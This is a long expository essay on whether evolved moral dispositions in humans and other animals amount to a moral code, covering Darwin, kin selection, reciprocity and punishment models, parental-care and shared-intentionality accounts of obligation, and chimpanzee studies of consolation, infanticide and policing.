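# Do Evolved Moral Intuitions Amount to a Moral Code, and What Follows for Moral Truth?

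## What counts as a moral code, and what metaethics asks

People judge some conduct right and other conduct wrong, often quickly and without working through reasons. Many other social animals console, help, protest and punish. Because of this similarity, biologists, psychologists and philosophers have asked whether such dispositions, in animals or in people, amount to a moral code, and whether their evolutionary origin counts for or against the idea that some moral claims are true. The answer to the first question depends on evidence about behaviour and minds, and on what "moral code" means. The second question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know.

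One experiment raises both questions. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put each free rat into an arena where its cagemate was shut in a small restrainer. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of the 30 free rats learned to push the door open and let the cagemate out.

A camera can record a rat freeing a trapped cagemate, but the rat's motive is harder to establish. The researchers think it acted to end distress, its own or the trapped rat's, and they grant that nobody can prove the inner motive of an animal that does not speak. It is also unclear whether the rat made a moral judgment. It may have wanted the door open without thinking that the cagemate ought to be free, or that a rat who walked past would have acted badly. A further question is whether freeing a trapped animal is truly good, or whether shutting it in was truly wrong, and facts about the rat's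 motives cannot answer that by themselves. Each step from a rat that cares to a rat with morals, and from there to morals that are somehow built into nature, needs its own argument.

### Two senses of "morality"

The question is difficult partly because the word "morality" has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* calls descriptive and normative. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that a person accepts for herself. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain conditions or, more loosely, the set of correct standards, whoever holds them. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality*, gives the example of a neo-Nazi, who has a morality in the descriptive sense because he holds beliefs and attitudes about moral matters,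 even though those beliefs may well be false or irrational.

"Are chimpanzees moral?" might mean "Do chimpanzees have moral standards?" or "Do chimpanzees behave well?" Fitzpatrick finds that even researchers testing whether chimpanzees have a sense of fairness conflate the two questions. A chimpanzee community could in principle live by standards that people find appalling and still have a morality in the descriptive sense.

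The descriptive sense needs narrowing, because groups endorse many codes that nobody would call moral. Law, for example, has explicit written rules, penalties and officials, and religion includes stories, usually about supernatural beings, that explain or justify what it requires. Subject matter is a poor guide because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone could grow up believing that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. Function is not a much better guide. Several psychologists define morality by its role in making cooperation possible, but many nonmoral judgements also help societies to run, and some moralities are dysfunctional. All moralities include some concern with harm, at least to members of certain groups, but they may have no other content in common. In *Morality*, the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett (2026) also calls the boundary of the moral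 unresolved.

Any definition is therefore partly a choice. From here on, a moral code means a set of standards that a group shares and that its members use to judge conduct, including conduct that does not affect them. The last condition matters most, because an animal that screams when another takes its food is reacting to its own loss, while a bystander who objects to the theft comes closer to applying a standard. The primatologist Frans de Waal is reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being because he sees little evidence that other animals judge the appropriateness of acts that do not directly affect them.

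The definition excludes the private code of a single person, which philosophers usually count as a morality, and it does not on its own distinguish moral standards from etiquette. It also covers only the descriptive sense of "moral code", so a group with vile standards can still have one.

### Dispositions, intuitions, norms and altruism

Dispositions, intuitions and social norms can each look like a moral code but fall short of one. A disposition is a standing tendency to act or feel a certain way in certain circumstances. An intuition is a quick judgement that does not rest on conscious reasoning. Barrett describes theories on which some moral judgements are fast, unconscious and driven by emotion, and points to "moral dumbfounding", in which people hold firmly to a moral verdict but cannot explain it. A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that group members maintain by rewarding conformity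 or penalising deviation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) distinguishes norms from mere regularities, such as everyone running for shelter in a rainstorm.

A mother who hurries to a crying infant shows a disposition, which a monkey may share. A passer-by who sees a parent ignore a crying child and immediately feels that this is wrong has an intuition. If the neighbours shun such parents, and other parents take more care as a result, there is a norm. If the neighbours share the belief that parents ought to answer a crying child, and judge even families they will never deal with by that standard, they have part of a moral code.

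On one prominent account of social norms, by the philosopher Evan Westra and colleagues, a group can have a norm even if none of its members thinks in terms of right and wrong. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat the swarm-mates that do not march. The marching counts as a norm on this account because other crickets maintain it by a penalty, though a cricket presumably has no ought-thoughts, which are mental states about how things should be, as distinct from how they are or will be. Human intuitions, by contrast, are already judgements, and they may supply much of what a moral code contains. But a thousand people who each recoil from the same act do not yet have a code if none of them treats the reaction as a standard for everybody.

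"Altruism" also needs careful definition, because it has a psychological and a biological sense. Psychological altruism is helping because one cares about the other's welfare, whatever the effect on reproduction. Biological altruism is behaviour that raises another's reproductive success while lowering one's own, whatever the motive. A father who looks after his daughter out of love is a psychological altruist but not a biological one, because her survival is part of his own reproductive success. A worker honeybee that dies stinging an intruder at the hive is the reverse case. Its death benefits the queen's offspring, and one can explain the sting without assuming that the bee cares about them.

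Opening a door probably doesn't reduce how many descendants a laboratory rat has, so the experiment is interesting for what it might show about the rat's psychology. Even if the rat did care, that wouldn't mean it was making a moral judgment.

### Darwin's conditional claim

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin thought the moral sense was by far the most important difference between humans and other animals. He also thought it "in a high degree probable" that any animal with well-marked social instincts, including parental and filial affection, would inevitably acquire a moral sense once its intellect was as developed, or nearly as developed, as a human's.

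Darwin's argument has four steps. First, social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy with them and help them, but only within its own group. Second, an animal with a developed mind keeps recalling what it did and why. It notices when a lasting social instinct gave way to a desire such as hunger, which was strong at the time but soon passed and is hard to recall vividly. The unsatisfied social instinct then produces discontent or even misery, which Darwin took to be the root of the feeling that one *ought* to have acted otherwise. Third, language allows the group to express its wishes, and common opinion about how each member should act for the public good becomes the main guide to conduct. Fourth, habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the community's judgement.

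The second step yields a conscience but not a code under the definition above, because a creature could regret its own lapses without holding others to any standard. Shared standards arise with language and public opinion, which Darwin grounded in sympathy because praise and blame would not influence an animal indifferent to how its fellows feel.

The claim is conditional and does not imply that any other species has met the condition, although Darwin did agree with the naturalist Louis Agassiz that dogs have "something very like a conscience." Darwin also did not expect every moral sense to have the same content. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

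### Three present positions

Some writers hold that certain animals are moral. The biologist Marc Bekoff and the ethicist Jessica Pierce define morality as a set of behaviours that "cultivate and regulate the complex interactions within social groups". On their definition, these behaviours affect how well others fare, and norms of right and wrong govern many of them. Wolves, elephants and rats are all moral in this sense, and human morality differs from theirs in sophistication. The philosopher Mark Rowlands makes the more limited claim that some animals sometimes act for moral reasons, even though they are not responsible for what they do.

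A second group calls such animals proto-moral, meaning that they have capacities from which morality is built, such as sympathy, but lack morality itself. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Flack and de Waal (2000) count food sharing, reconciliation, consolation and mediation in conflicts among the "building blocks" of moral systems. They write that monkeys and apes that do these things "may not be exactly moral beings". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Darwin in this group too.

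The philosopher Christine Korsgaard denies that other animals have even the "building blocks" of morality. Following Kant, she holds that the essence of morality is the ability to form and act on judgements about what one ought to do. This requires a creature to step back from its motives and ask whether it should act on them. She thinks no other animal can do this, so on her view no other animal is moral or even proto-moral, and morality marks "a break with our animal past".

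Fitzpatrick argues that these camps disagree mostly about the standard an animal has to meet, and surprisingly little about the data. The boundaries between the camps are also unclear. He lists a 2006 essay by the philosopher Philip Kitcher with the proto-moral view, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among defences of a sharp break. Both of these camps can accept Barrett's claim that moral judgement is uniquely human.

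Fixing a definition makes the question easier to investigate, but it does not show that Bekoff and Pierce are wrong, since they are free to use the word more widely. If a moral code requires that members of a group share standards and judge conduct that does not affect them, then even well-documented sympathy is not enough, and the relevant evidence is how bystanders respond. The full dispute over where the threshold should lie is a separate subject.

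### What metaethics asks

All of this concerns morality in the descriptive sense. Suppose one community holds that eating meat is bad and another that it is good. An anthropologist can report both codes accurately without deciding whether either community is right, or whether there is anything to be right about. Metaethics addresses that question. Its main positions are easiest to compare on a single claim, such as "It was wrong to shut the rat in the restrainer."

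Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Naturalist realists add that wrongness is a natural fact that observation can help establish. It might, for instance, consist in the suffering an act causes. Non-naturalist realists hold that wrongness is something beyond all natural facts, including those of biology and psychology.

Constructivists agree that the claim can be true but think its truth depends on the people who do the valuing. It may follow from principles they would accept under fair conditions, or from what they already value once they think it through. Expressivists think that a speaker who utters the sentence is fundamentally voicing disapproval or taking a stand, not describing a fact. Error theorists may dislike the restrainer as much as anyone, but they think that the speaker is trying to state an objective moral fact and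 that the claim is false because there are no such facts.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that, of the 1,719 professional philosophers who answered the question on metaethics in 2020, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. A more detailed question received 1,024 answers, and respondents could endorse more than one view.

| Position | Accept or lean towards | Endorse only this view |
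|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | 5.3% | 3.9% |

Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers in the target group completed the survey, and a vote would not settle the question anyway. But the most popular single answer was that moral facts are natural facts, which corrects the common impression that philosophers who take science seriously have mostly given up on moral truth.

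### Origins, truth and justification

Darwin's bee example drew criticism at once. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that if people generally accepted his theory, it would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Darwin answered that he hoped few people held their belief in virtue on so weak a basis. Cobbe's fear was about what people would do if they believed the theory. Even if she was right about that, the theory could still be correct, and there could still be moral truths.

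The philosopher Henry Sidgwick felt sure that a superior bee would aspire to a milder solution of the population question. He was in effect suggesting that a creature clever enough to have a moral sense could also use its intellect to correct its instincts. Darwin was doubtful, and pointed to human societies that had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls.

Natural history alone cannot settle whether the bees' "sacred duty" would be a real one. A realist can say that the bees would be mistaken, as people can be mistaken about the shape of the earth. A constructivist may say that bees with different values would have different duties. Both can accept the same account of how the bees' conviction arose. Explaining why someone holds a belief does not by itself show whether the belief is true. An evolutionary history of counting, for example, would not change the answers to sums.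 The history may matter more directly for constructivists, because they think the attitudes it explains help to make moral claims true.

Learning how a belief arose can undermine its justification without showing that it is false. Suppose someone believes it is noon because the clock shows noon, and then learns that the clock stopped months ago. It may still be noon, but she has lost her reason for thinking so. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, moral beliefs are in a similar position, because if selection favoured whatever convictions helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, people might hold those convictions whether or not they were true. Yet an evolutionary origin can also support a belief. Animals that misjudged the distance to a cliff edge left fewer descendants, which is some reason to trust eyesight. Justification depends on whether the truth of a belief played any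 part in producing it.

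## What evolutionary models say about the origin of moral dispositions

Whether truth had any part in producing moral beliefs depends on what did produce them, and natural selection is the usual candidate. Since the 1960s biologists have found several conditions under which an inherited tendency to help others spreads. Without such conditions the tendency should die out, because an animal that gives up food or safety for another tends to leave fewer descendants than a neighbour that keeps both.

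### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton set out the condition under which natural selection favors helping relatives. In his model, a gene variant makes its bearers help relatives, which leaves the helper with *c* fewer offspring and the recipient with *b* more. The variant loses copies through the helper but gains copies through any recipient that also carries it, as relatives often do because they inherited it from the same ancestor. If *r*, the degree of relatedness, is the chance that they share it in this way, the variant spreads when *rb* > *c*.

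For a full sibling, *r* is 0.5. Each parent has two copies of a gene and passes on one at random, so whichever copy the helper received, its brother or sister had an even chance of receiving the same one. If helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring, the variant therefore spreads only if the sibling gains more than two. If the sibling gains three, the variant gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for every 1 it loses. The benefit must exceed four for a half-sibling (*r* = 0.25) and eight for a first cousin (*r* = 0.125).

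This rule concerns biological altruism, such as a honeybee worker's fatal sting. The worker has few or no offspring of its own to lose, and the young it protects are mostly its sisters. An animal need not recognise its kin for the rule to apply. If it grows up among relatives, a tendency to help whoever is nearby can be enough.

Hamilton's rule also predicts favouritism. Kin selection could make a parent devoted to its own young and indifferent to everyone else's, so the conviction that a stranger's child matters as much as one's own needs further explanation.

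### Helping partners who help back

Unrelated animals also help each other. The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. One common set of payoffs to the first player is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First player defects | 5 | 1 |

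In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two defectors get only 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If the players meet only once, selection favours defection.

Now suppose that after each round there is a chance *w* that the same two players meet again. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each in every round, and since the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*), each expects a total of 3/(1 − *w*). Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Both totals are 6 when *w* = 0.5. When *w* is higher, constant defection earns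 less than tit-for-tat. At *w* = 0.9, it earns 14 points, compared with 30 for tit-for-tat.

Constant defection is only one way to cheat, though. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on against tit-for-tat, which beats steady cooperation when *w* is below two-thirds. Tit-for-tat also struggles when it is rare. With *w* at 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors earns 9 points per meeting, while the defectors earn 10 from each other. But if one in twenty of its meetings is with another tit-for-tat player, it roughly catches up, because each of those meetings earns it 30. Relatives living close together could have supplied the first cluster of tit-for-tat players.

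The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that human emotions regulate reciprocal exchanges. Gratitude moves people to return a favour, anger at cheats discourages cheating, and guilt prompts the cheat to make amends before the partner leaves. If he was right, selection for reciprocity could have shaped several feelings that now seem moral. But the model contains only moves and payoffs, so a player with none of these feelings could follow the same strategy.

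### Partner choice, reputation and punishment

In the repeated game, players can't leave each other, but real animals often can. This could help cheats, since a defector that found a new cooperator every round would earn 5 each time. But if partners leave after being cheated and the defector loses a round finding each new one, its average falls to 2.5, less than the 3 that each member of a cooperating pair earns. According to the anthropologists van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, social animals most commonly respond to an unfair partner by avoiding it and switching to another, and active punishment is rather rare.

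Reputation makes it even harder for defectors to move on to new partners. Suppose that members of a group help everyone except known defectors, that helping lowers the giver's fitness by *c* and raises the receiver's by *b*, and that the chance of knowing another member's record is *q*. A helper gains *b* − *c* on average. A defector loses nothing but receives help only from members who do not know its record, so it gains (1 − *q*)*b* on average. The helper does better when *qb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with *q* in place of relatedness. If *b* is twice *c*, helpers do better only when group members know each other's records more than half the time.

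Models in which animals choose partners by watching how their neighbours treat each other come closest to describing a bystander's judgement, because the watching animal responds to conduct that has not affected it. However, it may only be predicting how a neighbour would treat it, which is prudence and not yet a shared standard.

In large groups, withdrawing cooperation is a poor way to penalise one idler, because it also penalises everyone who did their share. Punishing only the idler avoids this, but Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish defectors provide a public good, which benefits the whole group. Members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others share that benefit, so selection favours them over the punishers when punishing reduces the punisher's own fitness.

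One solution is for group members to share the burden of punishing cheats. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which they do this collectively. Another solution is to punish those who fail to punish cheats.

Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) shows that punishment can sustain far more than cooperation. In a made-up example, ten people have a rule that each must put one unit of food into a common pot. If anyone refuses, each of the other nine makes that person lose 0.5 units and loses 0.1 in doing so. They treat anyone who refuses to punish the same way. Refusing to contribute therefore saves a member 1 unit but leads to a loss of 4.5, and refusing to punish saves 0.1 but leads to a loss of several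 units. Once the practice is common, each member does best to obey the rule and to punish.

If the rule instead required everyone to burn a unit of food, the whole group would be poorer and nobody would gain. Anyone who refused would still save 1 unit and lose 4.5, because the calculation doesn't include the rule's benefit. A rule can therefore be stable, and a group's members can enforce it zealously, even if it only harms them. The fact that people throughout a society uphold a rule is weak evidence that it is useful, and weaker evidence that it is right.

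Human rules seem to vary less in practice than they could in principle. Burkart, Brügger and van Schaik (2018), in *Evolutionary Origins of Morality*, accept that copying the majority could stabilise many different norms, but observe that people moralise some matters, such as harming others or neglecting one's children, more readily than others. Groups with ruinous rules may also lose out to neighbouring groups. Neither point guarantees that stable rules are good, because a rule can benefit a group at the expense of outsiders or its own weaker members.

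### The parental-care hypothesis

None of these models explains how an animal that helps, chooses partners and punishes could come to feel obligated to do its part. Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart look for the answer in parental care. They define minimal morality as having ought-thoughts, which they identify in animals by a motivation to help. They define minimal normativity as having expectations, or standards, for how others behave, which they identify by a negative response when a partner fails to meet them.

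A bird with young in the nest has to leave them to find food and bring it back uneaten. Its urge to care must therefore last while the chicks are out of sight, and van Schaik and colleagues regard this lasting urge as the root of felt obligation. Separation raises stress in both parents and young. In species where other group members help rear infants, the same mechanisms operate in the helpers.

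Extending Hamilton's reasoning, Trivers argued that parents and offspring want slightly different things. Suppose another month of milk gives an infant a benefit *b* but reduces its mother's later reproduction by *c*. She is equally related to all her young, so she does best to stop once *c* exceeds *b*. The infant is fully related to itself but only half related to a future full sibling, so stopping suits the infant only once *c* exceeds 2*b*. When *c* is between *b* and 2*b*, the infant demands milk that the mother does best to refuse. Van Schaik and colleagues interpret tantrums at weaning as reactions to a violated expectation. They add that common marmosets, small monkeys whose whole family raises the young, keep offering food that the young cannot extract themselves but stop sharing food that is easy to get. As the young grow older, adults refuse them even though the begging continues.

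On this hypothesis, the mechanisms behind parental care later evolved to support bonds between adults, first among kin and then among mates and unrelated friends. Touch and the hormone oxytocin are involved in both parental care and adult bonds. In wild chimpanzees, oxytocin rises after grooming with a bonded partner but not after grooming with another group member. Primates of several species are also more likely to help an animal that has recently groomed them. Each partner could still gain by doing less than its share, so each must monitor the other.

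The last step, from pairs to whole groups, is largely limited to humans. Among hunter-gatherers who share food across the camp, one idler affects everyone, so all have a reason to care whether others share. Language lets people state the rule, gossip about offenders and agree on a response. In other primates, van Schaik and colleagues find "rather scant evidence" that individuals impose norms on others, and they suspect that apparent group standards often arise because many animals react alike, each for its own reasons.

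The evidence for shared mechanisms makes this a plausible history of caring and attachment. It is less persuasive about obligation, because much of the argument depends on how the terms are defined. When a groomed monkey later helps its groomer, van Schaik and colleagues conclude that it experiences some obligation, "behaviorally expressed as motivation to reciprocate". But an animal can be strongly motivated without feeling obliged, as a hungry monkey is when it eats. Expectation is ambiguous in the same way, since an infant may scream when its usual milk does not come without thinking that its mother *should* have provided it.

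Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) gives a stricter account in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, describing the mental representation of a social norm by three properties that come in degrees: how many individuals the norm covers, how far one follows it for its own sake, and how strongly one wants to correct those who break it. A mother's devotion may score high on the second, but it covers only her own young and includes no wish to correct other mothers. Gonzalez-Cabrera doubts that great apes represent norms in this full sense, though he allows that the difference from humans may be one of degree.

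Van Schaik and colleagues can fairly reply that anyone searching for an origin needs a minimal definition, because the first stage will lack later features, among which they class the bystander's reaction. This justifies their search but not their statement that human morality is "not fundamentally different". If minimal morality is a lasting urge to help plus a bad reaction to being let down, many birds and mammals have it, but the thoughts about what one ought to do, which were part of the definition, remain unproven. Under the working definition of a moral code, the hypothesis describes parts of a code rather than a whole one.

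In *The moral psychology of obligation*, the psychologist Tomasello (2020) had already raised another difficulty in reply to Rachna Reddy and Henry Wellman, who proposed a similar origin in caregiving. Virtually all mammalian mothers care for their young, so why did a full sense of obligation arise only in the human line? Burkart and colleagues offer part of an answer. They compared 15 primate species and found that the best predictor of unprompted helping was how much care infants received from individuals other than their mother. Humans share infant care in this way and chimpanzees do not. On their account, our ancestors combined the large brains of apes with the helpfulness of communal child-rearers, and then became increasingly dependent on each other. But marmosets also share infant care, and Burkart and colleagues find no solid evidence that non-human primates take into account whether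 others behave helpfully. Their explanation therefore relies largely on interdependence, which is also Tomasello's starting point.

### Obligation and the shared "we"

On Tomasello's account, a change in the food supply meant that our ancestors had to collaborate or starve. They chose partners and hoped to be chosen themselves. Early humans also found an unusual way to improve bad partners. They protested and gave the offender a chance to reform before abandoning the partnership.

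Protest works this way only if the offender accepts it as legitimate, and Tomasello explains this acceptance by the structure of joint activity. Two people who hunt together form a "we" with a common goal and a role for each. The standards of a role apply to whoever fills it, so each can see that the partner is in the same position and equally deserving. If one slackens, the other complains on behalf of the partnership, and the slacker can agree because both belong to it. On this view, obligation is the pressure that "we" put on "me", and I feel guilty when I follow my own wishes instead.

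A second step came with larger groups, which Tomasello dates to about 150,000 years ago. People now had to cooperate with group members they did not know personally, and they recognised one another by shared customs. The "we" grew to include anyone who identified with the group, and role standards grew into norms that any member could enforce. This account includes the bystander's standpoint that the parental-care hypothesis lacks, but it ties the sense of obligation to group membership. Tomasello thinks people can feel sympathy for outsiders without feeling that they owe them anything, unless they come to see all of humanity as one moral community.

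Tomasello's evidence comes mainly from comparing children with apes. When two three-year-olds worked together to pull in rewards and one got more by luck, the lucky child evened up the rewards about three-quarters of the time, but almost never did so when they had not collaborated. Chimpanzees in a similar study let a partner take food equally often whether or not they had collaborated. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013) describes an experiment in which some children agreed to build a puzzle with a puppet while others worked on their own puzzle beside it. Those who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it and take over its role.

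The findings are more mixed than Tomasello's summary suggests. He lists not telling tales on a partner among the effects of a joint commitment, but Gräfenhain and colleagues found no clear difference in tale-telling or equal sharing. *The Sense of Commitment* argues that commitment in the strict philosophical sense requires common knowledge, in which each party knows that the other knows of the agreement, and that very young children may not understand this. The contrast with apes may also be weaker than Tomasello thinks. He reports that chimpanzees ignore a partner who stops cooperating, but *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* describes possible attempts by bonobos and chimpanzees to restart an interrupted game. Tomasello also acknowledges that rich data on children of all ages exist only for Western, educated, industrialised societies.

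The philosopher Philip Pettit raises the main theoretical objection in a commentary on Tomasello's article. It concerns what "acting together" means. In a thin sense, people act together when they want the same result, know that they all want it, and each do their part in a plan because the others will do theirs. Bathers could form a chain to reach a drowning child on these terms, but each would have only a practical reason to keep hold, and it is unclear where obligation comes in. In a richer sense, acting together includes a joint commitment, so that anyone who lets go has wronged the others. But then the account assumes the obligation it set out to explain.

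Tomasello replies that commitment comes in degrees. In one study, a child and an adult were collecting small rewards when a large one appeared that they could get only by working together. The adult only looked at the child with wide eyes and then at the reward. Children joined in, and if the adult then slacked off, they often scolded the adult as if for breaking a promise. An explicit agreement creates a stronger bond, so a gradual path might lead from mutual reliance to duty. The study makes that path easier to imagine, but these children already lived among people who talked about promises and fairness, so it cannot show how creatures without any notion of "should" acquired one.

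Some obligations also seem to involve no joint activity. In another commentary, the psychologist Julia Marshall describes a severely brain-damaged child who will never be able to collaborate with anyone but whose parents must still care for it. She and her colleagues found that children aged five to ten in the United States, India, Germany, Japan and Uganda said that a parent *has to* help a hungry or injured child. Tomasello answers that five-year-olds have already absorbed their group's ideas about family roles, and he predicts that two- and three-year-olds would not see any special parental obligation. He accepts, though, that his theory needs to cover parents, children and friends more fully, which brings the two accounts closer together. Our concern for others may come from parental care, and our sense of owing them something from joint work.

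Amanda Rotella, Adam Sparks and Pat Barclay offer a simpler proposal that does not need the "we". They suggest that a feeling of obligation reflects how much failing to act would damage one's relationships and reputation, over and above any concern for kin or for people one depends on. Where no such damage threatens, they expect little feeling. Tomasello objects that fear of what "they" will think is strategic, whereas guilt requires agreeing with the criticism. The reputation theory has trouble explaining why someone would feel obliged to keep a promise to a dead friend that nobody else knew about. It can do so by treating the feeling as an imprecise response that sometimes arises when nobody is watching.

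### What models can establish

A model can show that a disposition *could* spread, given certain costs, benefits and patterns of interaction. Such a result refutes the claim that selection can produce only selfish behaviour. Whether the disposition did spread that way is a historical question, and nobody measured *b*, *c* or *w* among early humans. Burkart and colleagues use living hunter-gatherers as a guide to ancestral life, reasoning that features shared by such widely separated societies are probably old. Even so, one practice can fit several models. A hunter who gives away meat may be feeding relatives, repaying a debt, building a good reputation, avoiding punishment, or doing all four at once. Other writers hold that moral judgement is a by-product of intelligence, in which case it may have spread without any advantage of its own.

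Evolutionary models also don't specify the motives behind behavior. A parent who loves a child and a parent who only wants the crying to stop will both feed it, and selection on feeding alone cannot favor one motive over the other. Similarly, tit-for-tat could describe the behavior of a grateful friend, a monkey that likes whoever groomed it last, or a short computer program.

Judgement is even harder to identify in a model, because the model represents a penalty only as a reduction in someone's payoff. The equations don't distinguish between a Mormon cricket eating a straggler and neighbours shunning a neglectful parent because they think she has done wrong.

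## Observations of animals in groups

People who watch animals in groups can learn what the animals do unprompted and how often, which the equations leave open. But the best-known observations are of single events. In one, a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois and lay unconscious. A gorilla called Binti Jua cradled him and kept the other gorillas away until keepers got him out. Admirers called her a hero, and the American Legion, a veterans' association, gave her a medal.

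At Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, a chimpanzee called Krom tried and failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. Her nephew Jakie then took it down and stood it upright in front of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Waal believes that Jakie understood what his aunt was trying to do and cared whether she succeeded.

Even if both stories are accurate, we can conclude little from them. Nobody knows how many gorillas would have ignored the boy or hurt him, or whether Jakie would have fetched the tyre even if Krom had not been there. If so, he may have wanted it himself and then lost interest. People also choose which stories to repeat. In one wild chimpanzee community, a male called Duane tried to lead a female, Lola, away from the group. When she did not follow, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died of her injuries. Duane's attack is as much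 proof that chimpanzees are murderous as Jakie's behaviour is that they are kind.

Even a single event can provide mixed evidence. *Behavioral responses of wild chimpanzees toward a juvenile* (Shimada and Yano, 2023) describes what happened when Volta, a young male in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania, fell from a tall tree and lay concussed. The other chimpanzees licked his blood, and some of their behavior looked like care while some was aggressive.

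Systematic records address selection bias because the observer writes down every fight or death, whatever follows. They are less useful for working out why the animals acted as they did.

### Comfort, play and the killing of infants

After a chimpanzee fight, a bystander will sometimes hug, touch or groom the loser. De Waal and van Roosmalen described this in 1979, and researchers call it consolation when the attention calms the animal that receives it. Observers have since reported it in bonobos, some monkeys, rooks, ravens, dogs, dolphins and horses. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) console a bereaved mother?* describes a single case that may extend this behavior to bereavement, in which group members became temporarily friendlier to a mother whose infant had died.

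An animal may console the loser of a fight out of sympathy or to maintain an alliance, and the loser would calm down in either case. Even if the motive is always sympathy, the comforter need not have any view about who was in the wrong, because a chimpanzee that started an unprovoked fight and lost could still get a hug.

Rules seem easier to see in play. Dogs bow to signal that they want to play, and a large dog often holds back when its partner is small. The biologist Marc Bekoff and others regard these as rules of the game, partly because dogs tend to exclude a player that gets too rough. Gonzalez-Cabrera objects that the same behaviour could come from individual preferences about play. A dog that enjoys long games can learn that biting hard ends them, and each partner that walks off may be reacting only to being hurt. If a dog refused to play with a bully after only watching it play with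 others, that would be better evidence of a shared rule, although the dog might still just be protecting itself.

In 2011, Rudolf von Rohr and other researchers proposed looking for the beginnings of social norms by studying bystanders instead of victims, since the evidence needed to come from an uninvolved onlooker. Infanticide looked like a promising case because adult chimpanzees tolerate behaviour from infants that they would not accept from older animals, and observers have reported bystanders protesting and stepping in when an adult attacks an infant.

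The largest record from a single community of chimpanzees attacking infants in their own group comes from the Budongo Forest in Uganda. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* (Lowe, Hobaiter and colleagues, 2019) reports 33 attacks on 30 infants, drawn from 24 years of field notes. It classes 11 as definite killings, 13 as almost certain or suspected killings, and nine as failed attempts. On several occasions, other members of the community defended the mother and infant. Most of the observed attacks involved loud calling and commotion, which often led field assistants to them.

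Chimpanzees could have a norm against infanticide and still kill infants, just as people commit murder despite laws against it. But the uproar over these killings is not proof of such a norm. Animals may scream because violence frightens them, and a defender may be a relative of the mother or a male who could be the father. Noisy attacks are also overrepresented in the record, because observers are more likely to miss quiet ones.

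One experiment removed some of these private stakes by using film. Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees’ Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, showed zoo chimpanzees clips of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant. For comparison, they also showed clips of chimpanzees cracking nuts and hunting a monkey, and of adults displaying and fighting. The New Daily (2015) reported that the animals looked at the infanticide about four times as long as at any other clip. Screaming could not explain the difference, because other clips contained it too. Males and females reacted alike.

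Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees watching the clips noticed a violation of their expectations of others. Yet the viewers stayed fairly calm. Gonzalez-Cabrera points out that only one reliably showed negative arousal, and he thinks curiosity is the better explanation. Rudolf von Rohr, quoted in The Quint, says that chimpanzees detect violations among strangers but react emotionally only to violations within their own group. This would explain the calm, but researchers cannot test it with clips of strangers.

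*Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* describes a later experiment relevant to the curiosity explanation. Chimpanzees could open boxes to watch videos, and they spent about as long on friendly encounters as on hostile ones. Unpleasantness alone does not seem to hold their attention, which makes it harder to attribute the infanticide result to a taste for violence. Surprise remains a good explanation. A chimpanzee that has hardly ever seen an infant killed will stare because the event is unfamiliar, and looking time cannot distinguish this from staring because it thinks the killing should not happen.

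### Breaking up fights

Some bystanders step into a fight between others without taking sides, which primatologists call policing. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues, 2012) was the first systematic study of policing in chimpanzees. The researchers watched their main group, 11 animals at a zoo in Gossau, Switzerland, for nearly 600 hours. The group was unsettled at the time, because a younger male, Dig, was displacing the top male, Ces, and the zoo had just introduced three new females.

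The researchers saw 438 fights and 69 cases of policing, all by Ces or Dig. In 31 cases the male walked up and stood close by, and in 26 he ran between the fighters. The fight stopped at once in 60 of the 69 cases, and in only one case another animal attacked the male who had stepped in. Both males were much more likely to act when more than two animals were fighting.

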